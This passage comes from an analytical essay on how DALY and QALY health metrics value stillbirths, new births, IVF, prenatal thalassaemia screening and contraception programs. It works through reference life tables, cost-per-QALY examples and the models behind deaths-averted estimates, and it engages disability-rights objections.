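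The choice of reference table affects how much infants count compared with adults. Anand and Reddy compare the death of a newborn boy with the deaths of two 40-year-old men. On South Africa's own figures for 2016, the boy loses 60.2 years and the men lose a total of 55.2. On the world table, the boy loses 86.6 and the men 94.4, so the order reverses. Anand and Reddy think the local table is better for choosing between health programs within a country. But the study uses a single standard because comparing countries by their local tables would make a death count for less where people die younger.

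### Birth as the starting line

The study begins counting at live birth. Dandona and Solberg (2023) point out in *Recognising stillbirth as a loss of life* that a baby born alive at 24 weeks who dies immediately adds about 86 DALYs, while one who dies in the womb at 40 weeks adds none. *Global, regional, and national stillbirths at 20 weeks' gestation or longer* estimates that there were 3.04 million stillbirths at 20 weeks or later in 2021, including 2.11 million at 28 weeks or later. Deaths in the first 28 days after birth came to 2.19 million. At 86.6 years each, the stillbirths at 28 weeks or later would alone add about 183 million DALYs.

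The burden study estimates stillbirths but reports them as separate numbers and rates, outside the DALY total. *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)* warns that officials may take a separate statistic less seriously when they allocate money. Leaving stillbirths out of the total can also make good care look harmful. Suppose better care during labor means that ten babies who would have been stillborn are born alive, and one of them dies the next day. The DALY total for that year rises by 86.6, although the care saved nine children.

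Phillips and Millum, in *Valuing Stillbirths*, expect planners who rely on such measures to put little value on preventing stillbirths. *Stillbirth should be given greater priority on the global health agenda* argues that a stillbirth and a newborn's death should have similar value. Some analysts already include fetal deaths in DALY estimates, as in *The cost-effectiveness of a program to reduce intrapartum and neonatal mortality*, a study of a hospital in Ghana. But excluding them remains common. Leisher (2025), in *Stillbirths must be part of the conversation on newborn health*, puts stillbirths at 26% of deaths under age five and notes that the usual counts leave them out.

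Including stillbirths in DALYs requires assigning a loss to each one. The article *Stillbirths* proposes recalculating life expectancy with each stillbirth as a life of zero length. If life expectancy is 70 and there are 20 stillbirths per 1,000 live births, the adjusted life expectancy is about 68.6. Multiplying the difference by the 1,000 live births gives about 1,373 lost years, or 68.6 per stillbirth, which is nearly as much as a newborn's death. The article also describes an earlier proposal in which the loss rises from zero at 28 weeks to that of a newborn's death at birth. If the rise were steady, a death at 34 weeks would count for about 43 years on the world table. A third option, counting only the harm to the mother's health, avoids having to value the lost life, but the *Global report* finds that it produces very low numbers.

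Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, considers views on which losing future life keeps getting worse for a child after birth, as she develops memories, desires and a sense of her own future. He thinks some such view is probably correct but can't find a precise formula for it. A fetus can probably feel pain from about 28 weeks, children recognize themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, and they start to understand themselves as lasting through time at about three years. The theories don't specify how much each step matters. In a model by Plant and colleagues, a five-year-old who dies with 65 good years ahead loses the equivalent of 65 years if a child's connection to her future is complete at age 5, but only 21 if it is complete at 15, and 12 if it is complete at 25.

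Until the 2010 edition, the burden study had rules with a similar effect. It gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age, and it discounted future years. Under these rules, deaths around age ten counted the most. Discounting alone, at the 3% a year common in health economics, reduces a newborn's 86.6 years to about 31 and a 40-year-old's 47.2 years to about 25. The newborn's death then counts for about 1.2 times as much as the adult's, instead of 1.8 times. The study has dropped both adjustments, but many cost-effectiveness analyses still discount.

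A child who is never conceived adds no DALYs. The study does count infertility as a health condition when a couple wants a child, but the 2010 edition gave it a disability weight of only 0.011. At that weight, twenty years of infertility add 0.22 DALYs, about as much as eight months of tuberculosis.

### Why minimize DALYs at all?

Campbell considers three possible justifications for judging health programs by the DALYs they avert: averting DALYs might improve the health of particular people, bring the population closer to ideal health, or produce more years of healthy life.

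When every option contains the same people, the three answers agree. Suppose there are *N* people, the ideal lifespan is *L*, and together they live *H* years of healthy life. Ignoring the refinements of the reference table,

DALYs = *N* × *L* − *H*

If *N* is fixed, the only way to lower the total is to raise *H*, and every year gained goes to somebody who would have existed anyway. An added birth raises *N* × *L* by 86.6 and *H* by the number of healthy years the new person lives.

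The table applies each justification to a child who would live 80 healthy years. Figures are in healthy years, and positive numbers are gains. Saving a newborn is worth 80 years rather than 86.6 because her death at 80 will still add 6.6 DALYs. The infertility example is Campbell's and assumes that a cure averts 5 DALYs for the couple themselves.

| | Improving particular people's health | Closing the gap to ideal health | More years of healthy life |
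|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a newborn | +80 | +80 | +80 |
| One added birth | 0 | −6.6 | +80 |
| Curing one couple's infertility | +5 | −1.6 | +85 |
| Weight on new lives | 0 | about −1/12 | 1 |

These are in effect three of the rules from the previous section, applied to health instead of wellbeing. The left column is the rule that counts only people who exist either way, the middle column is a critical-level rule with the level set at 86.6 healthy years, and the right column is the total view.

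**Improving particular people's health** is the most natural aim for medicine, but it can't explain a sensible response to the Zika epidemic. When a pregnant woman catches Zika, her baby may develop microcephaly, which leaves the child with a small head and an underdeveloped brain. Brazil had roughly 200 reported cases of microcephaly a year from 2010 to 2015, then 5,280 between November 2015 and February 2016. Campbell cites an estimate of about 30 DALYs per case, or roughly 158,000 for those few months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised couples who had traveled to affected areas to wait at least three months before conceiving. In Puerto Rico, a network of clinics gave free reversible contraception to women who wanted to postpone pregnancy.

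Waiting may have averted many DALYs, but it improves no child's health because a couple who wait, like the woman with a vitamin deficiency, have a different child. Although the parents may be better off, the 30 DALYs come from the child's life.

This justification still works for treating a patient who already has tuberculosis. It weakens as the time horizon grows, because fewer of the people affected would exist either way.

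**Closing the gap to ideal health** works well as a goal in the Zika case, because a healthier child falls less short of the ideal, whoever that child is. But ordinary children fall short too. In Campbell's example, curing the couple averts 5 DALYs, but their child, who will die at 80, adds 6.6. By this measure, the treatment makes health worse by 1.6 DALYs, even though the couple are better off and nobody is worse off.

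Campbell's numbers favor the treatment. At a disability weight of 0.011, a couple would need about 455 years of infertility to lose 5 DALYs. If the cure averts a more realistic 0.22 DALYs, the child adds 30 times as many. The child's 6.6 DALYs is also too low, since people who reach 80 have more than 6.6 years left in the reference table, and most of them will have been ill at some point. Discounting at 3% reduces the child's loss to about 0.6 DALYs, because it lies eighty years in the future, but it also reduces the couple's gain to about 0.17.

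Better health would not solve the problem, because even someone who dies at 100 after a lifetime of perfect health adds to the DALY total. Remaining life expectancy is above zero at every age. DALYs also lead to a health version of the sadistic conclusion. A baby who dies at birth adds 86.6 DALYs, while fourteen people who live to 80 in full health add 92.4 between them, so by this standard it is better to add the baby than the fourteen people.

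A planner could respond by lowering *L*. With an ideal of 40 years, a healthy life of 80 would count as a gain of 40, so new lives would get a weight of one half. In the formula above, changing *L* doesn't affect choices between options with the same people, because it changes every option's total by the same amount. The burden study chose its lifespan as an aspiration for people who already exist. Once *N* can change, that lifespan also sets how long a life must be for a birth to be worthwhile, a purpose nobody chose it for.

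**More years of healthy life** avoids both problems. Waiting out the Zika epidemic leads to a child with more healthy years, and curing infertility helps the couple and adds a healthy life. But a planner could "avert" DALYs just by persuading people to have more children. This conflicts with neutrality about adding people. Campbell also finds it odd to treat never existing as a health loss, since nobody suffers it.

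*The disvalue of death in the global burden of disease* (2018) points out that DALYs already include losses that nobody experiences, since years of life lost begin only when a life has ended. A defender of counting people never born could cite this as a precedent, but I don't think the two cases are alike, because a dead person existed and had a future to lose.

Counting healthy years also never gives a life a negative value, even if it is bad for the person living it, because disability weights stop at 1. A child who lives ten years in severe pain at a weight of 0.9 still adds one healthy year. Many short lives can also outweigh a long one, since 81 children who each live one healthy year add more in total than one person who lives 80 healthy years.

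### Preventing human extinction

These differences are largest when the question is whether there will be any future people. The Lancet Commission on 21st-Century Global Health Threats plans to measure health threats, including threats of human extinction, in DALYs.

If the aim is to improve particular people's health, preventing an extinction that would happen next year matters a great deal, because billions of living people would otherwise die. Preventing one that would happen a century from now may count for almost nothing, because hardly anyone alive by then would have existed regardless of what we do now.

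If the goal is to close the gap to ideal health, extinction can count as an improvement. Suppose a million people are born each year and everyone lives 80 healthy years, so 80 million people are alive, with an average age of 40. Extinction today would take 3.2 billion healthy years from them. It would also prevent all later births, each of which would have added 6.6 DALYs. Those births would have added 3.2 billion DALYs after about 485 years, so if humanity would otherwise last longer than that, extinction gives the lower total. If people lived only 70 healthy years, the threshold would be about 148 years.

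If the aim is more years of healthy life, the loss from extinction is the same 3.2 billion years plus another 80 million for every year of births it prevents. Over a century, the prevented births add 8 billion years to the loss, more than twice the loss to people now alive.

Campbell concludes that this last aim suits the Commission best, despite its problems. That is reasonable if preventing extinction should count as a large gain in health. But under this aim, a new life also counts as much as a saved one in every other decision, including those about infertility and contraception. Someone who rejects that weighting could value humanity's survival for reasons other than health and leave it out of the DALY total.

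### Describing disease and choosing policies

Most of these problems don't arise when researchers use DALYs to describe disease. To find out whether malaria or heart disease caused a greater loss of healthy life in Mozambique in 2021, they take the people who lived there that year as given. A larger population will have a larger DALY total, but researchers can divide by the number of people to compare countries.

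The creators of the DALY also meant it to guide spending from the start. In *Disability-adjusted life years*, Anand and Hanson (1997) objected that the DALY's supporters had not separated measuring disease burden from allocating resources, which require different information, and argued that allocating resources to minimize total DALYs is inequitable. In its 2003 guide to cost-effectiveness, which Anand and Reddy quote, the World Health Organization acknowledges that DALYs averted by a program require "a different calculus" from the global burden. But the difference it describes concerns how to measure years of life lost, and changing the life table would not settle how to value a birth.

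In a cost-effectiveness study, the DALYs averted are the total without the program minus the total with it. If analysts follow a fixed group of patients, *N* × *L* is the same in both totals and cancels out. If they simulate a whole country for a century, including births, *N* × *L* may differ between the totals. Infertility treatment would count as a small gain in the couples' health in the first kind of model, but it could count as a loss in the second, which would also include their children's illnesses and deaths.

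## Whose health counts in studies of fertility treatment and prenatal screening

Many health agencies judge treatments by their cost per QALY gained. With QALYs, unlike DALYs, an ordinary birth can't count as a loss of health for the child. But analysts still have to decide whether the child's QALYs count as a gain.

### How a cost-per-QALY study works

An analyst compares a treatment with an alternative, such as no treatment, and estimates the costs and health effects of each. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, and a formula based on the general public's preferences converts their answers into the quality score used to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Full health scores 1, death scores 0, and states worse than death score below 0.

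The cost per QALY is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it provides. In an example from *Irresponsibly Infertile?*, a drug that costs £10,000 a year extends someone's life by 15 years at a quality of 0.5. It adds 7.5 QALYs for £150,000, or £20,000 per QALY. A funder compares this figure with a limit, because money spent on the drug can't be used to improve other patients' health.

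The analyst must also decide whose QALYs to include. Abel (2026) explains in *An exploration of health economic approaches in pregnancy* that analysts using the standard method of NICE, which evaluates treatments for England's health service, count effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers. A woman who has in vitro fertilization (IVF) is clearly a patient, but her child will exist only if the treatment works.

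Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau (2014), in *Whose QALYs Count in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses?*, examined how analysts handle this choice. They looked at treatments ranging from IVF and prenatal genetic testing to screening for chlamydia, an infection that can cause infertility. They found nearly 150 studies, including 12 papers on theory, and observed four patterns:

- Studies of treatments meant to raise fertility tended to count the QALYs of the resulting children, while studies of treatments meant to lower fertility tended to ignore them.
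- Studies of treatments that affect fertility indirectly tended to ignore children's QALYs.
- Many studies avoided the issue by reporting something else, such as the cost per birth defect avoided.
- Even studies of similar treatments used different methods.

Counting a child's QALYs in full gives new lives a weight of 1, and ignoring them gives a weight of 0. Analysts tended to use whichever weight made the treatment look better. The published version of the review, *Evaluating Cost-effectiveness of Interventions That Affect Fertility and Childbearing* (2015), covers 108 studies and adds that recent ones were no more consistent than earlier ones. The search was targeted, not systematic, so the review doesn't establish how common each practice is.

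Analysts may have produced this pattern without meaning to favor the treatment. Couples who have IVF want a child and people who use contraception don't, so the analysts may have counted what patients hoped for. But fulfilling those hopes benefits the patients, and that doesn't justify counting a child's own years of health in one study and not in another.

### One IVF program, three answers

Suppose 100 women in their early forties each have one cycle of IVF. Keller and Chambers (2022), in *Valuing infertility treatment*, put the cost of a cycle at about $12,000, so the 100 cycles cost about $1.2 million. If 5% of them lead to a birth that would not otherwise have happened, each of those five births costs about $240,000.

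*Syllabus PCC 2*, a set of course slides from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, gives lifelong infertility a quality-of-life score of 0.88. If having a child raises a parent's score to 1 for 40 years, the parent gains 4.8 QALYs, or about 2.6 after discounting at 3.5% a year. Abel and Quaife estimate in *A pregnant pause* that a healthy baby born in the UK can expect about 27 QALYs at the same discount rate.

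| Whose health counts | QALYs per birth | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Mother only | 2.6 | about $94,000 |
| Both parents | 5.1 | about $47,000 |
| Both parents and child | 32.1 | about $7,500 |

A funder willing to pay up to $50,000 per QALY would reject the program if it counted only the mothers, but accept it if it counted both parents. If the funder counted only the mothers and children, it would accept the program at any weight on new lives above about 1/12.

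The parents' figures depend heavily on how much infertility is assumed to lower the quality-of-life score. If it lowered the score by only 0.011, the disability weight in the 2010 burden study, treatment would cost about $1 million per QALY when only the mother is counted. It would still cost under $9,000 per QALY when the child is also counted, because the child's 27 QALYs make up nearly all of the total.

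The same 27 QALYs would count against contraception. Abel and Quaife describe a "pregnancy paradox." A planner who maximized only women's QALYs would try to minimize pregnancies, since every pregnancy carries some risk, but one who also counted the QALYs of possible children would almost always reject abortion for an unintended pregnancy. Counting children's QALYs has a less extreme result if a woman only postpones having a child, because the later child's QALYs largely replace the earlier child's.

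Keller and Chambers oppose counting the child's QALYs as a benefit of IVF. They argue that QALYs measure improvements in patients' health, and that conceiving someone does not improve that person's health. They add that an analyst who credits IVF with a child's QALYs should also count the QALYs of children not conceived as a loss from contraception, an implication they find ethically problematic.

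Their argument resembles Narveson's case for neutrality, and it faces a version of Broome's objection. Suppose one IVF method produces healthier babies than another, perhaps because it leads to fewer twins. If a child's QALYs never count, the babies' better health is a reason to choose that method only because it lowers medical costs and makes parents happier. If the QALYs count only when comparing two methods that both produce a child, the analyst needs to explain why they don't count when the alternative is no child.

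### Measuring births instead of QALYs

Most studies of infertility treatment report the cost per live birth or pregnancy, according to Keller and Chambers. This measure works well for comparing two IVF methods. But a funder who knows that a live birth through IVF costs $240,000 still doesn't know whether to pay for IVF or hip replacements.

The cost per birth defect avoided can be even less informative, because it counts two different outcomes equally. Taking folic acid can prevent a defect in a child who is born anyway, while a prenatal test followed by an abortion prevents the defect by preventing the birth.

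Another approach is to estimate what people would pay for a birth. In *Does in vitro fertilization (IVF) treatment provide good value for money?*, Keller, Botha and Chambers (2023) asked Australian taxpayers to choose between fertility programs that differed in seven respects, including the success rate and the extra tax. The choices implied that an average taxpayer would pay A$2.23 a year to raise the success rate by one percentage point. Dividing by 1% gives A$223 per taxpayer, which they call the *value of a statistical baby*. The name follows the *value of a statistical life*, the money value of preventing one death, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk.

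The value to all taxpayers together is much larger. Australia had 44,616 treatment cycles a year, so raising the success rate by one percentage point would produce about 446 more births. The country's taxpayers, who numbered about 14.3 million, would pay a total of A$31.9 million for this, or roughly A$71,400 per birth.

Keller and colleagues then used Australian IVF registry data to simulate 100,000 women in each of ten age groups. For women aged 38 to 39, a birth from the first full cycle cost A$82 per taxpayer, a net benefit of A$141. A birth from the eighth cycle cost A$237, a net loss of A$14. At least seven cycles were worth funding for women under 42, but none were for older women, whose births cost up to A$2,481 per taxpayer.

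A separate analysis using a limit of $50,000 per QALY supported fewer cycles: seven for women under 30, one for women aged 38 to 39, and none from age 40. It evidently did not include the child's whole life, because 27 QALYs at $50,000 each are worth $1.35 million, more than the cost of even the most expensive births in the study.

Oddly, the survey method's value of A$71,400 per birth depends partly on the size of Australia's IVF program. If taxpayers would still pay A$2.23 for each percentage point but Australia had 100,000 cycles a year, the implied value of a birth would fall to about A$31,900. With 10,000 cycles, it would rise to about A$319,000. Of the three inputs that Keller and colleagues varied one at a time, the number of cycles generally had the largest effect on the results.

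The survey also doesn't show whether taxpayers were paying for the parents' happiness, the child's life, or both. Keller and Chambers count the "intrinsic value of a newly created life" among the things such a survey captures. Such a survey can therefore include the value they exclude from QALYs, but only to the extent that taxpayers care about it. Even if the whole A$71,400 were for the child, it would be about a nineteenth of the $1.35 million that the QALY limit implies for saving a newborn.

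### Combining a mother's health with a fetus's

Once a woman is pregnant, analysts must decide how to count the health of a fetus that might never be born. Abel, Dakin and colleagues (2024), in *How are maternal and fetal outcomes incorporated when measuring benefits of interventions*, reviewed 127 studies of treatments during pregnancy that used QALYs or DALYs. Analysts counted only the fetus in 59 studies, only the pregnant woman in 13, and both in 49. Thirteen of the fetus-only studies evaluated treatments for infections such as HIV and syphilis, even though the infected women also stood to benefit.

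A broader review by Lamsal et al. found a similar gap. Of 174 studies of care around pregnancy and birth, 62 considered the health of both women and children (reported in Healthcare Economist, *Whose health outcomes should be considered for maternal-perinatal interventions delivered during pregnancy*, 2024).

When analysts counted both the mother's and the child's QALYs, they usually added the two. A stillbirth then counts as the loss of a whole lifetime of QALYs, which is more than would be lost if the mother died. Other studies measured the loss of a fetus by its effect on the mother. In one, her quality-of-life score was 0.99 after a live birth and 0.91 after the death of the fetus. Even if that difference lasted 40 years, it would come to only 3.2 QALYs before discounting.

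One study treated mother and baby as a single unit with 131 years of life ahead, and experts scored each combination of outcomes. They gave the pair a score of 0.6, or 78.6 QALYs, if the baby had a permanent nerve injury in the arm, and 0.03, or 3.9 QALYs, if the baby was healthy but the mother died, even though that baby could expect to live 76 years.

Abel and colleagues also found a NICE committee that had counted the loss of a fetus as 10 QALYs, a little over a third of the 27 QALYs expected for a healthy newborn. The committee based this number on its members' opinion rather than deriving it, but readers can at least see it and dispute it.

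### Screening for thalassaemia

Prenatal screening often changes whether a particular child is born. One example is screening for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. People with its most severe form need blood transfusions throughout life, and without treatment they often die before age three. Screening programs test pregnant women, and usually their partners, to find couples at risk. If a further test shows that the fetus has the disease, the woman can choose to end the pregnancy.

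In *Systematic review of economic evaluations in thalassaemia screening programmes globally*, Massey, Phommasone and colleagues (2026) found ten studies, none of which used QALYs or DALYs. Several compared the cost of preventing an affected birth with the cost of caring for a patient. Koren and colleagues estimated that in northern Israel prevention cost $63,660 per affected birth and care cost $1,971,380 per patient. In Thailand, Malasai and colleagues compared three ways of testing. Testing both partners from the start prevented a larger number of severe cases than the cheapest method, at an additional cost of $2,779 per case.

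Comparing screening costs with treatment costs perversely makes screening look more worthwhile when better treatment extends patients' lives. The Israeli study assumed that patients live to 50. If they lived to 60 at the same yearly cost, lifetime care would cost about $2.4 million, so preventing a patient's birth would save more. The calculation includes the cost of keeping patients alive but not the value of their lives to them.

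Using QALYs or DALYs would not settle the matter, because the two can give opposite answers. Massey and colleagues point out that ending an affected pregnancy may avert many DALYs while producing no QALYs. Suppose a child with thalassaemia would live 50 years at a quality of 0.7, which makes 35 healthy years. With the ideal lifespan of 86.6 years used earlier and no discounting, the possible outcomes are:

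| Outcome | Healthy years (QALYs) | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| The affected child is born | 35 | 51.6 |
| The couple have no child | 0 | 0 |
| The couple have an unaffected child instead | 80 | 6.6 |

An unaffected child is 45 QALYs or 45 DALYs better than an affected child, but having no child is the worst outcome in QALYs and the best in DALYs. If the planner counts children's QALYs in full, ending affected pregnancies increases the total only if more than about 44% of the couples later have an unaffected child they would not otherwise have had. In DALYs, screening looks beneficial whatever the couples do afterwards.

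The 44% excludes children whom couples would have had anyway, because they appear in both totals. An analyst would need to know how many children couples want and how a diagnosis changes their plans, but a count of affected births prevented doesn't include that information.

### Official guidance and proposed rules

NICE's focus on patients and carers leaves open whether a child conceived through IVF counts as a patient. NICE has nonetheless used QALYs to evaluate IVF, modeling 198 combinations of diagnosis, pregnancy history and years of infertility for its fertility guideline. Where QALYs don't apply, its guidelines manual allows analysts to use cases averted or another disease-specific measure, according to Keller and Chambers.

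In the United States, the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine recommends considering the full range of costs and benefits to society. Abel and Quaife take this to include a fetus's health over its whole later life, along with the mother's quality of life and lost earnings. But counting all benefits doesn't settle whether coming into existence is a benefit.

In a 2023 report on carrier screening, Ontario Health measured cost-effectiveness by the additional cost per affected birth avoided, partly because QALYs were hard to estimate. *Methodological Questions of Cost-Effectiveness Calculation of Health Technologies Aiming to Improve Fertility*, which draws on a review of 13 agencies' websites, calls the cost per additional child the most straightforward measure. It also allows analysts to count the child's lifetime QALYs, so two analysts could follow its advice and reach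 very different conclusions.

*To be or not to be* (Luyten, Verbeke and Schokkaert, 2022) argues that existing guidelines implicitly recommend counting all future lives, although analysts don't do so consistently. It proposes counting only "necessary" lives, which will exist whatever the health service chooses, and excluding "potential" lives, which depend on the choice. Analysts would then exclude children conceived through IVF, as well as children who would have been conceived if contraception had not been used.

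This rule is consistent, but it is close to counting only people who exist either way. If one child replaces another after thalassaemia screening, neither child exists in both outcomes, so the rule does not count the 45 additional healthy years. A looser reading would count the health of "the couple's next child," whoever that turns out to be. That would favor screening when couples try again and would also explain the advice to delay pregnancy during the Zika epidemic. But it would not settle the case of couples who might stop having children.

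Abel and Quaife instead propose deciding whose health counts by what the care is intended to do. If a woman and her doctor want a healthy birth, the analyst counts the health of the fetus or future child. If they want to prevent or end a pregnancy, the analyst counts only the woman's health. The rule respects women's choices, but it formalizes the pattern that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau criticized. A planner could fund 100 additional births through IVF, prevent 100 through contraception, and record a gain of 2,700 QALYs for the children, even though the total number of births had not changed. Abel and Quaife acknowledge that their approach may leave inconsistencies.

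The intention rule is also hard to apply to screening, because many women decide what to do only after they get the result. The same test can lead one woman to prepare for a child with thalassaemia and another to end her pregnancy.

In her later work, Abel moved away from seeking a single rate for trading off a mother's health against her fetus's. She had planned a survey to measure how people make this tradeoff, but came to think that approach oversimplified pregnancy. From interviews with pregnant women, she identified six themes that shape their decisions: autonomy, their own health, the fetus's health, building a family, social context and morality. Her framework helps analysts notice factors they have left out, but not decide how much weight to give them.

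### The disability-rights objection

Disability-rights advocates object to screening programs that succeed by reducing the number of people like them who are born. If a planner counts preventing an affected birth as a gain, each person born with thalassaemia counts as a failure, however good her life is. Massey and colleagues raise a related concern about QALYs. Comparing a person with a chronic disease to no person at all could look like putting a value on that person's life, which may help explain why none of the ten studies used QALYs.

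Leaving out QALYs doesn't avoid this problem. A study that counts the cost of a patient's care but none of the good in her life in effect gives that life a negative value. A QALY calculation would at least credit her with 35 healthy years, so the objection applies more strongly to the cost per birth prevented than to QALYs. QALYs still give a year of her life less weight than a healthy person's year, using scores that usually come from the general public rather than patients.

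One reply to the objection is that a couple can choose not to have a child with thalassaemia without thinking less of people who have it. They may worry about the child's pain or about whether they can afford the treatment. I think this is a good defense of the couple, but not of a health ministry that sets out to reduce affected births to save money.

Another reply is that screening can also help parents who continue the pregnancy. Massey and colleagues expect early detection to become more useful as gene therapies become more widely available. A planner can reflect this by measuring whether women get information in time to use it, whatever they then decide. In England, Bryan and colleagues estimated that having primary care clinics test women first, and fathers only if needed, cost an extra £13 for each additional woman screened within the first 70 days of pregnancy, compared with screening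 by midwives. Using this measure doesn't require placing a value on the child, but a health ministry would still have to decide how much timely information is worth.

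## Counting deaths averted by preventing births

Nobody can observe a pregnancy that did not happen, so organizations that supply contraceptives estimate their results with models. These models start from something countable, such as packs of pills, and estimate the number of deaths averted. That number includes women who survive, but many of the child deaths in it are counted as averted because the child was never born.

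### From contraceptives to deaths averted

Three of the best-known models are Impact 2, Adding It Up and the Lives Saved Tool. Impact 2 comes from MSI Reproductive Choices, a charity that provides contraception and abortion. Adding It Up comes from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports access to both. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Lives Saved Tool for planning maternal and child health programs.

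Suppose a charity supplies 13,000 packs of pills. With the method and default figures of Weinberger, Fry and Hopkins (2023), in *Impact 2 version 6*, the calculation goes like this:

1. Thirteen packs protect one couple for a year, so the charity has supplied 1,000 *couple-years of protection*.
2. Without contraception, 1,000 women who want to avoid pregnancy would have about 440 pregnancies in a year. With typical use of the pill they have about 90, so the pills avert 350.
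3. If 40% of unintended pregnancies would end in abortion, and 20 in every 1,000 births are stillbirths, about 47% of the pregnancies would end in a live birth. That makes 163 births averted.
4. Multiplying the 350 pregnancies by the risk of dying from an unintended pregnancy gives the maternal deaths averted. At a risk of 200 per 100,000, the answer is 0.7.
5. Multiplying the 163 births by a coefficient for the country gives the child deaths averted.

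The first step measures the supply of contraceptives rather than their use, so pills that are never taken still count. In *Estimating Unintended Pregnancies Averted from Couple-Years of Protection (CYP)*, Darroch and Singh (2011) cite a definition that makes this focus on supply explicit. The second step uses the same pregnancy rate everywhere because attempts to estimate regional rates gave inconsistent results. In its leaflet *Impact 2* (2026), MSI Reproductive Choices tells users to report all results as estimates only.

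The Lives Saved Tool starts with a planned rise in contraceptive use, and a linked module calculates how far fertility will fall. *Predicting high risk births with contraceptive prevalence and contraceptive method-mix* explains that the tool then projects fewer maternal and child deaths because there are fewer births, while death rates stay the same. *The effects of family planning and other factors on fertility* states that the module does not simulate the programs that would raise contraceptive use.

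The online calculator for Adding It Up divides a budget by the average yearly cost per contraceptive user to get the number of users, then multiplies that number by fixed ratios (Guttmacher Institute, *Family Planning Investment Impact Calculator Methodology*, 2026).

| | Lives Saved Tool | Adding It Up calculator | Impact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Planned rise in contraceptive use | Money spent | Contraceptives and services supplied |
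| Births averted | Calculated from the fall in fertility | Fixed ratio per user | Share of the pregnancies averted |
| Maternal deaths averted | Follow from fewer births and abortions | Fixed ratio per user | Pregnancies averted × risk per pregnancy |
| Child deaths averted | Births averted × child death rate | Not reported | Births averted × birth-spacing coefficient |

The Guttmacher Institute (2025) estimates that £107 million of British aid in 2024 provided contraception to 11 million women and couples, preventing 3.7 million unintended pregnancies, 1.3 million unplanned births and 3,910 maternal deaths. That is about one maternal death prevented for every 330 births prevented, and about 0.34 pregnancies prevented per user. The institute earlier recommended a ratio of 0.25 pregnancies per user, which would have lowered the estimate of pregnancies prevented by about a quarter. It estimates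 that US aid of $607.5 million prevents 17.1 million pregnancies and saves 34,000 women's lives a year.

DKT International (2025), a nonprofit that sells contraceptives, uses MSI's calculator. For 2024 it reports averting 26.4 million unintended pregnancies, 43,394 maternal deaths and 206,145 child deaths.

Governments and donors use the Lives Saved Tool to model their own plans, so it has no headline figure of its own. In 2014, the US aid agency USAID used the tool's methods to project that American programs could save 15 million children and almost 600,000 women by 2020. C-Fam's *Saving Lives Without Leaving Survivors* examines that projection. C-Fam is an advocacy group that opposes abortion and objects to these family planning programs.

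All of these figures depend on what women would otherwise have done. Weinberger and colleagues cite a program in Honduras that greatly increased its services without raising national contraceptive use, because its clients had switched from other providers. Impact 2 lets an organization correct for this by separating new users from people who already used contraception. According to *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning*, the Adding It Up method assumes that people who lose a service use nothing instead. But Silverman and Kaufman (2021), in *Evaluating Contraception for Inclusion in Health Benefits Packages*, point out that some women would buy contraceptives privately if public funding ended.

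### Safer births and fewer births

*Changes in the distribution of high-risk births* distinguishes two ways contraception can reduce child deaths. Contraception can change which births happen, so that fewer are high-risk. A birth is riskier when the mother is under 18 or over 34, already has three or more children, or last gave birth less than two years earlier. Contraception can also reduce the number of births, so that there are fewer children who could die.

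Suppose 6% of children die before the age of five, and 1,000 women would each have another child soon after their last. In the second row below, they all wait, and better spacing reduces the risk to 5%. In the third row, they have no further children.

| | Births | Deaths before age five | Children alive at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| Births happen later | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
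| Births never happen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Later births mean ten fewer deaths and ten more surviving children. Preventing the births means 60 fewer deaths, but the 940 children who would have survived are never born either.

As in the Zika case, the children born later are different people. A planner that counts only people who exist either way would therefore give no credit for the children in the second row, although that row is better than the first on almost any other view.

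There is good evidence that very short gaps between births are dangerous. *The associations of birth intervals with small-for-gestational-age*, a meta-analysis, found that gaps under 18 months were associated with up to 83% higher odds of infant death. Families with short gaps may differ in other ways, such as income, so *When and Where Birth Spacing Matters for Child Survival* also compared siblings. Within the same family, lengthening a gap of less than about 24 months still reduced the risk substantially.

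Turning this into a number of deaths averted by contraceptives is harder. *Harmonizing Methods for Estimating the Impact of Contraceptive Use*, a joint effort to align several models, calls child deaths their weakest element. Impact 2 counts only the effect of spacing and, by design, excludes deaths averted because fewer children are born. But its coefficients for 198 countries come from a 2011 analysis that drew its pattern of birth gaps and child mortality from only three countries (Tanzania, Vietnam and Uzbekistan). That analysis treats each couple-year of protection as lengthening the gaps between births, even for women who want no more children and so have no next birth to make safer. Its developers, Warren Stevens and David Jeffries, also warned that a single coefficient may overstate the effect of large programs.

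### How the credit changes with child mortality

If a model credits contraception with averting the deaths of children who are never born, the size of the credit depends on the child mortality rate. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2025), from the United Nations Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation, puts worldwide mortality before age five at 77 per 1,000 births in 2000 and 37 in 2023. The table shows the effect of averting 1,000 births at different mortality rates.

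| Deaths before five, per 1,000 births | Deaths averted | Survivors who are never born | Births averted per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| 77 (world, 2000) | 77 | 923 | 13 |
| 60 | 60 | 940 | 17 |
| 37 (world, 2023) | 37 | 963 | 27 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – |

The same contraceptives were thus credited with averting about twice as many deaths in 2000 as in 2023. Vaccines and better newborn care reduce this credit because they save some of the children whose deaths contraception would otherwise have averted. C-Fam's *Family Planning and Newborn Survival* found this pattern in successive editions of *Adding It Up*. Between 2009 and 2017, the number of births that contraception could avert fell by 5%, while the number of infant deaths it could avert fell by 25%.

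Credit for better spacing also tends to be larger where more children die. DKT's figures, which use Impact 2, show 617 child deaths averted in Brazil from 454,802 pregnancies and 1,116 in Burkina Faso from only 50,246, or about sixteen times as many deaths averted per pregnancy. Unlike preventing births, which leaves fewer living children, safer spacing leaves more.

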